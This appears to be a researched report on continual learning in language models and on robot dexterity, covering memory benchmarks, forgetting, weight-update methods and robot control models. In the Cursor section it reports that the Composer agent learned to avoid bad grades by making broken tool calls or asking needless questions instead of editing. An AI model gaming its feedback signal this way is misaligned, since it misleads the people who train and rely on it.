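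*Continual-ARC*, from November, includes GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model though not the company's strongest. It uses 25 puzzle rules from the first version of ARC. Each rule comes up eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap, and each conversation starts fresh. The system is penalized for every wrong answer and every worked example it asks for, so a system that remembered a rule perfectly would incur no penalty when the rule came back. Lenton and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna in three off-the-shelf agent programs, with and without their memories, and then tested it on new puzzles with the same 25 rules. The memories did not measurably reduce its penalties.

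The programs were partly at fault. In one, a note carried over to later sessions only if the model marked it for general use, and the model never did. Another loaded its notes every time, but they held only general advice. When the researchers told the agents to save anything that might help later, one program cut its spending by 42%, while the savings of the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers then gave the agents an expert procedure, which was to write a short script for each rule, check it against the examples, store it and run it again when the rule returned. With this procedure, all three programs cut their spending by 62% to 72%. GPT-6 Luna could make good use of stored experience once a person had explained what to store, whereas an employee is expected to work that out alone.

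*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on work that looks more like a job. Its 120 series of five assignments cover roles from finance to healthcare, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The agents keep their notes throughout, while their weights stay fixed. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the series, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments. These scores are weak evidence about learning, because an agent can fail an assignment that is too hard for it, and one failure blocks the rest of the series.

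Some results are more favourable. *ContinualSkillBench* gives agents 100 connected subtasks in each of five fields, in order of difficulty. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely between models and fields.

Such results vary partly because earlier tasks may contain little that helps with later ones. To control for this, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, in *AGENTCL*, built two kinds of series from coding, research and language tasks. In the first kind, a later task can reuse a solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier one. In the second, there may be nothing to reuse. Differences between memory designs were clear in the first kind of series but barely visible in the second, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agent worse. A benchmark of unrelated tasks could therefore make a good memory look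 useless. But real jobs mix related and unrelated work, so a good memory also has to avoid making the agent worse when it holds nothing relevant.

AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench both measure whether experience improves later work. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which tests what a system can do with new facts beyond repeating them. The facts come from the news, changes to open-source software and the histories of individual users. A system must replace facts that have gone out of date, combine new facts with what it already knew, use a fact when the question only hints at it, and recognise what it doesn't know. Methods that retrain the weights and methods that retrieve text both showed systematic failures on the benchmark.

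An employee who has seen a mistake go badly stops making it, without having to look up what happened. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) tested 17 models for this kind of automatic change in behaviour, and none scored above 66% overall. The models were far better at picking up a preference (75.0%) than at learning not to do something (17.6%).

### Could long contexts and good documentation be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that models may not need to change their weights on the job at all. After each task, a model would write a few short notes to keep permanently in its context window, along with detailed documentation to store on disk and read when needed. The essay works through an example with a window of a million tokens:

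- A task takes up 500,000 tokens, which leaves 500,000 for permanent notes.
- Each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes, and the model does ten tasks a day, so the notes grow by 10,000 tokens a day.
- The space lasts 500,000/10,000 = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, compress them and carry on. With only 1,000 new tokens a day, the space would last more than a year. The essay uses made-up numbers to show how much room there is, and acknowledges that current models aren't very good at writing or using notes. It proposes training them to do both by scoring a model on how well fresh copies perform with the notes it leaves behind.

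Space has not been the main problem in the tests, although the arithmetic is correct. GLM-5.3 Flash had stored the rules it needed, but the software failed to show them. The agents in the database series had room for the correct facts but kept using the outdated ones.

A larger context window can even make performance worse. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a single session and compared the results with the same tasks done in fresh sessions. In some tasks the agents acted as assistants on a simulated phone, and in others they fixed problems in real software projects. With a window of 200,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 percentage points worse. The researchers then repeated the software tasks with a window of a million tokens, which held almost the entire history. All three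 models did worse with the larger window, falling below their fresh-session results by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Most of those tokens were raw history, so a well-edited set of notes might not have this effect. But in the essay's example, the models' window would be nearly full by day 50.

The agents did become more efficient with experience, writing 20–60% less output per task. On the software projects, they looked through fewer files before they started editing. Some of this saving came from unchecked habits. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether the phone held more. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts made sure they had fetched everything.

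The best evidence for the essay's optimism comes from the same paper. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, before any use, on sequences of tasks in one continuous session, and rewarded it for results on later tasks as well as the current one. This is close to the essay's proposal. On software projects, which were not part of this training, the model still did 6.0 points worse in a long session than in fresh ones. A version trained on the same material one task at a time did 21.9 points worse. Developers can evidently train models to manage accumulated experience, and most have probably only begun to do so.

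Patel's claim therefore holds. Current products keep useful facts and procedures between sessions, and sometimes work faster because of them, but no test has shown a system that improves over months as a good employee does. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench is 120 hands of poker, and Asawa has said longer ones are still to come.

How much this matters depends on the job. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the newsletter Infinite Faculty, points out that a language model may find new results in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently. According to the essay, models are weakest at cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next one easier. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton and colleagues tested the systems for this on 100 puzzles whose rules were unfamiliar but shared building blocks with those of the earlier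 puzzles. None of the agents' notes or stored programs measurably helped. When the researchers instead trained the weights of a small model during the series, with a stronger model as its teacher, the small model spent 29% less on the unfamiliar puzzles.

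## Can new knowledge be trained into a model after release?

A developer can retrain a released model's weights at any time, and usually does so before releasing the next version. Updating them continually from one user's work is much harder, because one user provides little training data and training on it tends to damage the model's existing knowledge.

### Why one user's work is hard to learn from

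Suppose an agent has spent a week chasing a firm's late payments, and its developer wants to train the lessons into its weights. The simplest method is to train the model to predict the week's transcript, as in pretraining. But Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that people improve at a job by keeping a few insights, not by recalling each day word for word. The transcript doesn't mark which lines hold the insights. It is also tiny compared with pretraining data, and a single passage in pretraining barely changes the model. The developer therefore has to make larger updates or train on many paraphrases of the same points, and both shift the weights strongly toward one narrow topic.

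Training new knowledge into a released model usually causes catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the model already had. A network's abilities share the same weights, and training changes those weights in whatever way reduces the error on the new material. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* explains that nothing in this process protects the old abilities. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. When the training could change every weight, the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. Researchers have known about the problem for more than 35 years, but in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) wrote that a theory of when and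 why it happens was still lacking, and offered one for wide networks.

A developer can reduce forgetting by changing the weights less, but then the model also learns less. This trade-off is called the stability–plasticity dilemma and has been known since Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s. Mixing old training data in with the new also reduces forgetting, but the amount of old data to rehearse grows as the model learns more. The brain seems to avoid much of the problem by using two systems, as *Transformer* describes. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly.

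Remembering everything may not be the right aim. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) that prioritizing old knowledge can slow adaptation when the world keeps changing. For example, a payments clerk will make mistakes if they remember last year's rules as firmly as this year's.

Serving many customers adds another difficulty. Providers process requests from many users together, which is efficient because all the requests go through the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, points out that separate weights for each customer would break up these batches. Training one shared model on everybody's work would keep the batches intact, but a habit that suits one firm could then do harm at another.

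Every update also produces a model that nobody has tested. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". Many alignment methods also assume a single, unchanging base model, according to the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025). A provider that updated a separate model for each of 1,000 business customers every week would have 52,000 new versions to check each year.

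### Changing a few weights, or adding some

Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by restricting which weights could change. They replaced one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model looks up only a few for each token. Before each update they scored every slot that the new text used:

score = share of lookups on the new text × log[ / (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

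The background was 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot that appears in all of them probably does something general, such as handling grammar, and it scores log(1,001/1,001) = 0 however often the new text uses it. For a slot that appears in none of them, the second factor is log(1,001), or about 6.9. Lin and colleagues then trained only the 500 slots with the highest scores. The model learned the trivia at least as well as before, and its score on the other questions fell by 11% instead of 89%.

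That is a large improvement, but the test used a small model and isolated facts. The model also had its memory table from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models after pretraining and again found little forgetting.

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the correction to a table of weights W is the product of two thin tables, A and B:

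new W = W + αBA

The number α sets the strength of the correction. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million weights. If A is 8 by 1,000 and B is 1,000 by 8, the correction needs only 16,000. Developers normally find A and B by training, which takes too long to repeat for every document a user opens. LoRA alone also doesn't prevent forgetting. In Lin and colleagues' test, the score on the other questions fell by 71%.

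Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the correction, A and B, in one pass from the main model's internal activity as that model reads a document. The second network learned to produce corrections that make the main model predict the same words without the document as it would with the document in its context window. On a reading test, a 2-billion-weight model with the correction but without the passage reached 82.5% of the performance it had with the passage in its context window. The update took less than a second, while the standard way of training a passage into the weights took more than 100 seconds and worked less well.

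The method has since scaled up quickly. *Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated corrections for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, from documents of up to 4,096 tokens. The model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the correction, compared with 63.4% without it. But it was given the correct preceding tokens at each step, so the result doesn't show that it could use what it had absorbed to answer a customer's question or do a task. A document is also a much tidier source than a week of work, where someone first has to decide what was worth learning.

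### Using the model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation makes use of the fact that models learn well from their context window. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave one model two roles. The student sees only a task, x. The teacher is the same model, but it also sees an expert's example answer, c. The student writes an answer, y, and the teacher assigns its own probability to each token of that answer. Training then reduces the gap between them:

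loss = average over the student's answers of log[P(y | x) / P(y | x, c)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 10%, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6, so training makes that token less likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and the token has no effect. Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results from a variant that weights the comparison by the teacher's probabilities. Their teacher was a running average of the student's weights.

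Unlike RLVR, this method needs no automatic check of the result, and it gives feedback on every token instead of one grade at the end. It also causes less forgetting than training a model to copy the expert, because the student practises on answers it would already write. The teacher's output differed from the original model's about half as much as the output of a model trained to copy the expert did.

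Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-weight model could learn new knowledge, using Wikipedia articles it had never seen about natural disasters in 2025. Some questions were indirect, such as which countries had required humanitarian aid that year. Answering them required the new facts, but the questions didn't mention those facts.

| Method | Every detail correct | Indirect questions |
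|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the context window | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the article to read. In a separate test, the model learned three skills in sequence, including tool use and medical reasoning, and kept each one while learning the next. The method seems to work better with larger models. On chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary training in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Some forgetting remained, and training took about four times as long. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical comparison, finds little difference between the two kinds of training when a model has only one task to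 learn.

Patel suggests using the method for learning on the job. The teacher would be the model at the end of a long session, with everything it had learned still in its context, and the student would be a fresh copy. This could work well, but the student can learn only what the teacher worked out. The agents in the database tests often kept using outdated prices, and distilling such a session would train that mistake into the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert examples and left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

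Google's "sleep" framework also has a model teach itself. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, built it for models in which some layers update often and others rarely. The fast layers take in new material, but later updates would erase it. Before that happens, the model stops taking input and goes through several steps:

1. It adds a small set of new weights to a slower layer.
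2. With all other weights frozen, it trains the new ones until the model's output after the coming update matches its output before.
3. It applies the update and clears the fast layer's temporary weights to make room.
4. In a "dreaming" stage, it writes its own practice texts, trains separate copies on them, and learns to write more of the kind that help.

The sleep models had between 1 and 8 billion weights. In one test, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With in-context learning alone, it lost most of its gains, but a version with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. In another test, the model trained on 200 passages and then answered questions without seeing the passages. It got 46.2% right, compared with 31.9% before training and 43.2% for the best earlier method. Google's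 method kept knowledge better than the methods it was compared with, but it still got more than half of these questions wrong, and the model needs extra weights each time it sleeps.

### Updating during use

Test-time training changes the weights while the model reads. In the version by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens it makes one update:

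new weights = old weights − step size × average gradient of the prediction error

The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The model is updated once per 1,000 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that preserves what the model learned in pretraining. During pretraining, Tandon and colleagues also chose the starting weights based on how well the model would predict after such updates, which made the updates far more useful.

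With 3 billion weights, the model predicted text of this length slightly better than a standard model that uses all the earlier text, and it ran 2.7 times as fast. But its weights reset for each new text, so nothing it learns in one session carries over to the next.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues had a model change its own weights without using gradients. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights, access to those weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a programming environment. The model wrote code to change the weights, tested the changed version and decided whether to keep it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

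The edit, however, only raised one setting by 0.5 across many layers. The model then ran out of tokens less often, but it had not learned any mathematics. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight sessions, and every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another. Smaller models did much worse, and a 9-billion-weight version's score fell from 47.5% to zero after it edited itself. Fan and colleagues have shown that a model can find and fix a fault in itself, which is impressive but a long way from learning a job.

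### Cursor's completion model

One released product does learn continually from its users. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company uses reinforcement learning to train Tab on whether programmers accept or ignore its suggestions, and releases new versions throughout the day. One cycle takes an hour and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

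The aim is to show a suggestion only when the programmer is likely enough to accept it. For example, suppose an accepted suggestion earned three points and a rejected one lost one point. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it would be 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that after this training, its model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

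Tab does learn after release, through changes to its weights. This works because every request tests the same skill and programmers accept or reject each suggestion within seconds. A programmer who saw 1,000 suggestions a day would need more than a thousand years to produce as much feedback as Tab gets in one day. The model learns what programmers in general accept, and all users get the same updated weights. By contrast, somebody who chases late payments has perhaps a few dozen difficult customers, may wait months to find out whether a firm letter worked, and needs to learn things that are true only at that company.

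Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, with a new version every five hours. The gains were small, according to a summary by daily.dev. The agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to avoid bad grades, for example by making broken tool calls or asking needless questions instead of editing.

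### Can frozen weights imitate a learner?

Byrnes argues that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitating people. He imagines a network that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million rounds of play, and a second network that trains on recordings of the whole process. Once the second network's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce millions of weight updates inside its temporary activity to keep improving as the first one did. Byrnes accepts that a network can imitate a few such updates, but argues that it cannot imitate millions. A language model may likewise imitate what an expert knows today without being able to change as the expert would over the next 20 years.

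Byrnes disputes the idea, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has entertained, that a long enough context window could replace learning in the weights. He doubts that a model with a textbook on a wholly unfamiliar science in its context could criticise the field and build on it. His argument still stands for long, cumulative learning, although reinforcement learning, which isn't imitation, has made today's models much better at learning within a session. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games are good evidence of that improvement, but its weights were frozen too, and working out a small game takes far less new knowledge than founding a science.

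Byrnes's argument does not rule out the methods in this section, because they change the weights. He leaves open whether a system that does this could work. When a reader raised Doc-to-LoRA, he replied that it did not meet his definition, which requires new ways of understanding the world as well as new information.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* is more hopeful. It argues that models already have vast knowledge in their weights and learn quickly in context, so a reliable way to move what they learn in context into their weights could bring rapid progress. It bases this on Titans and Hope, two earlier Google designs that update some of their weights during use, and expects similar techniques to reach leading models fairly soon. The largest Titans and Hope models trained from scratch had 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, respectively. Sutton is even more confident about forgetting,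 which he called "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast.

The jump from 2 billion weights in Doc-to-LoRA to 284 billion in *Internalizer* within eight months supports the essay's claim that methods are waiting to be scaled up. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that people still have to feed these systems neatly prepared data, which is a good reason for doubt. The new methods mostly fit that description, since they start from lists of facts, chosen documents, expert answers or graded problems. Preventing forgetting may turn out to be easier than choosing what to learn.

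### Did 2026 bring a satisfying solution?

In August 2025 Amodei said Anthropic had "some evidence" that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Douglas went further, predicting that a satisfying solution would come in 2026.

With less than four weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction has not come true. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, the most relevant recent announcement from a large laboratory, still said on 27 October 2026 that models "remain largely static" once deployed. Fan and colleagues started from the same premise in their November paper. A laboratory may have a better method that it has not made public, and "satisfying" is open to interpretation, so somebody content with saved notes and long context windows could say that Douglas was right. But products with those features have yet to show the steady improvement over months that made continual learning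 seem important, and the methods that change weights have mostly been tested on models far smaller than the ones people use. Amodei's remark is harder to judge, since a problem can be easier than it looks and still take longer than a year to solve.

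## Why do robots still handle objects poorly?

A new office worker can open the post, find a mug and make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen on their first morning. The best robots of 2026 can do parts of this, usually after training on similar tasks and often with a person ready to step in. They recognise objects and follow instructions fairly well, because both abilities now come from language models, but their hands are much less reliable.

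### What hands have to do

A person taking a match from a box has to squeeze hard enough to hold it without snapping it. The fingers hide the match as they close on it, so the eyes are little help if it starts to slip, and the person has to correct the grip within a fraction of a second. The next object may be a grape, a charging cable or a wet glass, each of which needs a different grip.

In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes a video from a Swedish laboratory that shows what happens when the sense of touch is missing. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip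 of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This pattern is now called Moravec's paradox. He thought it arose because evolution had refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are not especially good at it.

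Moravec's original version covers seeing and moving around as well as handling objects. Computers have since become good at recognising objects, and robots at walking, as the title of Vargas (2026), *Home robots can already walk*, suggests. Walking is easier to learn than handling because a walking robot deals mostly with its own body and the ground. Developers can simulate both well enough for the robot to practise in the simulation. A hand has to deal with things that bend, crush, tangle and stick, so a video of a robot doing a backflip is little evidence that it can handle objects well.

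### How a vision-language-action model works

Many of the newest robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a VLA from the startup Physical Intelligence.

The larger part of π0.7 has 4 billion weights and began as Gemma 3, a Google model that had already trained on text and images. This pretraining helps the robot work out what someone means by "the object I would use to eat soup". It doesn't teach the robot how to hold a spoon. That comes largely from demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely while a computer records the pictures, the positions of the joints and the commands. Often the operator moves a second copy of the arm and the robot copies it. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the average value of:

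log P(the operator's next movements | recent pictures and joint positions, instruction)

In other words, the model learns to expect what a skilled operator would do next. To move, it repeats four steps:

1. It takes in pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the last few seconds, and the current joint positions.
2. The larger part of the network combines these with an instruction such as "pick up the peeler".
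3. A smaller part, with 860 million weights, starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 successive movement commands.
4. A simple controller drives the motors to carry out the first 15 or 25 commands, and a new set then takes over.

On most of the company's robots, which carry out 50 commands a second, the model plans one second ahead and replaces its plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. It has no touch sensors, so it can detect a slipping object only from camera images or joint readings.

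Demonstrations vary in quality, and a model that copies all of them tends to average good technique with bad. Ai and colleagues labelled each recording used to train π0.7 with its speed, its mistakes and a quality score from one to five, then asked the trained model for fast, faultless work of quality five. In a laundry-folding test, adding more recordings of lower quality kept improving the model trained with these labels, but could make a model trained without them worse. The labels also let π0.7 learn from failed attempts, which developers would usually throw away.

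### Chat models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July, tested whether general chat models can control robots without this kind of training. It compared twelve models from five companies. In some tests, a model set the forces or movements itself, one step at a time. In others, it wrote a control program, trained a controller by reinforcement learning, or gave instructions to a controller that someone else had trained.

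The robots included a simulated pendulum, a four-legged robot, a humanoid with 29 joints, and an arm in a simulated kitchen. The average score across robots and tasks, excluding high-level navigation, rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the steady improvement came from tests in which a ready-made controller handled the details of movement.

None of the models ever got the humanoid up from the floor, even though the simulator paused while they generated each command. Berman and colleagues concluded that today's leading models cannot control a humanoid without a separately trained policy, a network that turns simple commands into coordinated joint movements. Balancing in real time would take about 83 commands a second, but a chat model produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

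The models did little better with the arm, even though it was bolted down and could not fall over. They received a picture and force readings after every movement, but completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark that purpose-built VLAs do well on. The model in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 98.35% of 2,000 attempts, so the difficulty of the arm or the tasks does not explain the chat models' low scores.

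Berman and colleagues found that the models mostly needed better spatial orientation. When Mythos Preview could move a marker over the gripper's camera image and read off the object and distance at that point, its success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Extra reasoning made little difference to most models and sometimes made them perform worse. Long reasoning has helped enormously in mathematics, so this result fits Moravec's observation.

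The models were more useful as supervisors of a VLA called MolmoAct, whose movements they could accept, change or replace. On familiar tasks, every model did worse than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview lost points by overriding it too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A language model seems to help most when a robot's trained movements don't fit the situation.

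These results are already a little old. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested the newer GPT-6 Astra in 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks in September and compared it with leading purpose-built models, although GPT-6 Astra received written background information that they did not. The 5.5% should therefore be read as a figure for the models of early 2026, and may well be too low for the newest ones.

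### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying up and wiping up spills. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. Ai and colleagues report that it often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it has trained on, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. They say their dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is really new.

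Other tests show a similar drop, usually from a lower starting point.

| Model and test | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7, tested by its maker on real robots | Often above 90% | 60–80% |
| wall-oss-preview, tested by its maker in simulation | 53.9% | 34.3% |
| π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, in simulation | 0–100%, depending on the task | 24% |
| A VLA on a low-cost real robot, eight tasks | – | 27% |

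The second row comes from *X2Real* (2026), the third from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) and the last from *VLA-REPLICA* (2026). The tests differ too much to rank the models against each other. The averages also don't show that the robots struggle with tasks that leave little room for error and involve contact that a camera can barely see. In simulation, π0.5 took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87% of the time, but never fitted a part onto a square peg or put a shape into a shape sorter. The models in *X2Real* almost never plugged in a charger, drove a screw or put a ring on a rod.

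Some other failures have little to do with dexterity. The robot in *VLA-REPLICA* put bread on a plate in 73% of attempts, but it pressed a button the requested number of times in only 7%. Pressing a button four times takes no more dexterity than pressing it once, so the robot probably failed to keep count.

Longer household jobs are even harder. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined the winning entry in a 2025 contest of 50 simulated household tasks. The entry completed so few tasks that the analysis relied on a score that gives partial credit.

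According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics is one of the most advanced systems and can do complex tasks it has seen before, but it is highly likely to fail at anything else.

In one test, π0.7 controlled a robot about as well as trained people did on their first try. Ten experienced operators and π0.7 each tried to fold a T-shirt with a large industrial arm that neither had used for folding. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. But the operators were working by remote control through two-fingered grippers, and they would presumably have done far better with their own hands.

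π0.7 can also pick up some new jobs quickly. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. In an early experiment, it succeeded only 5% of the time. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving their explanation, it reached 95%, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*. Ai and colleagues then trained a model to give such instructions itself, so that the robot could do the job alone about as well as with a coach.

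Sutskever doubted that anyone could soon teach a real robot a new skill quickly. Robots can now learn a job quickly if it recombines movements they already know, but his doubt probably still applies to new movements, such as threading a needle. The critics' claim about skilled hands therefore still holds, but in a weaker form.

### Robots at work and robots on video

A demonstration can show the best of many attempts, and the robot may not be acting on its own. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, and five had no statement either way. The columnist Thomas Black writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* (2026) that robots doing backflips and dances are usually controlled remotely by a person or running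 a fixed program.

A deployed robot has to do the same job all day for a customer. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) gives Physical Intelligence's figures for two robots deployed by its partners. A laundry robot at a dry cleaner's ran autonomously 92% of the time, or all but about five minutes an hour. A warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The figures don't include a human worker's speed at either job.

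The figures also leave out how many hours a robot works between failures, which a buyer would want to know. Even with a 99% success rate, a robot packing 165 items an hour would fail about every 36 minutes. A Physical Intelligence partner that packs orders praised the newer models for causing "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people still step in often enough to get tired. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a November paper, still calls reliability in real deployments a fundamental challenge.

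*Frontier Models for Every Robot* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes how a customer gets a robot to work. The customer records demonstrations of the task, trains the model on them, tests it, and uses the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one partner's robot had learned to smooth the rough edges of small metal parts. Another partner has a wheel loader filling dump trucks at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. These machines are useful, but each was trained for a particular job, whereas a new employee can usually start from a short explanation. Investors expect much more than this. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October the company was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion, though it had no revenue yet.

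Homes are harder than warehouses because no two are alike. NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, is the best candidate for a counterexample to Marcus's prediction of "all demo and very little product" in 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO was due to reach American homes at the end of the year, for $20,000 or $499 a month. In October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, described NEO as already on sale but controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

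With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Marcus's prediction has held. People can buy a home humanoid, so "very little product" is more accurate than "no product", but the robot is remotely operated and doesn't do housework autonomously. The prediction was risky, because Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, claimed in January that humanoid robots would reach human-level ability this year. Elon Musk now says that Tesla might sell its humanoid, Optimus, to the public by the end of 2027.

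### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Figure and Tesla have bet on training humanoids with video of people using their hands, which is much cheaper to collect than remote-control demonstrations. Brooks thinks this cannot work. He starts from machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, he argues, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form suited to the task, which they could do because people had long been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text.

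- **Speech:** Systems break sound into frequency bands, with methods that came partly from telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs to hear.
- **Images:** Networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, an idea taken from the visual systems of cats and monkeys.
- **Text:** Models work with tokens, which come from writing.

Nobody has a comparable way of recording touch and playing it back. A video of a hand turning a key shows where the fingers are, but not how hard they press or what the person feels when the key catches. Remote-control demonstrations are only a little better, because the operator usually feels almost nothing through the robot. Brooks concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data and that more of it will not help. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be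 more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, which is a reason to check his argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

Researchers who are scaling up robot data have responded with results. To show how far robots had to go, Brooks had pointed to fifteen challenges by his colleague Benjie Holson that any eight-year-old could do, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that it had solved a series of very difficult challenges in a "Robot Olympics" by training its latest model further. It also reported that its models become able to learn from videos of people as the models are scaled up. π0.7 has since used two-fingered grippers, without a sense of touch, to make peanut butter sandwiches, peel vegetables and operate an espresso machine, with no extra training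 for each task.

That is strong evidence against the idea that a robot needs touch to do anything useful with its hands. It is weaker evidence that video is enough, because π0.7 also trained on a large number of robot demonstrations. Brooks had also quoted Holson's view that folding towels and T-shirts needs little force and no finger sensing, and that an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. The hardest tasks in the simulated tests, which involve pegs, plugs and screws, are closer to the ones Brooks's argument is about. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match, but she took four times as long, which a factory could not afford, and she had a lifetime of experience with touch.

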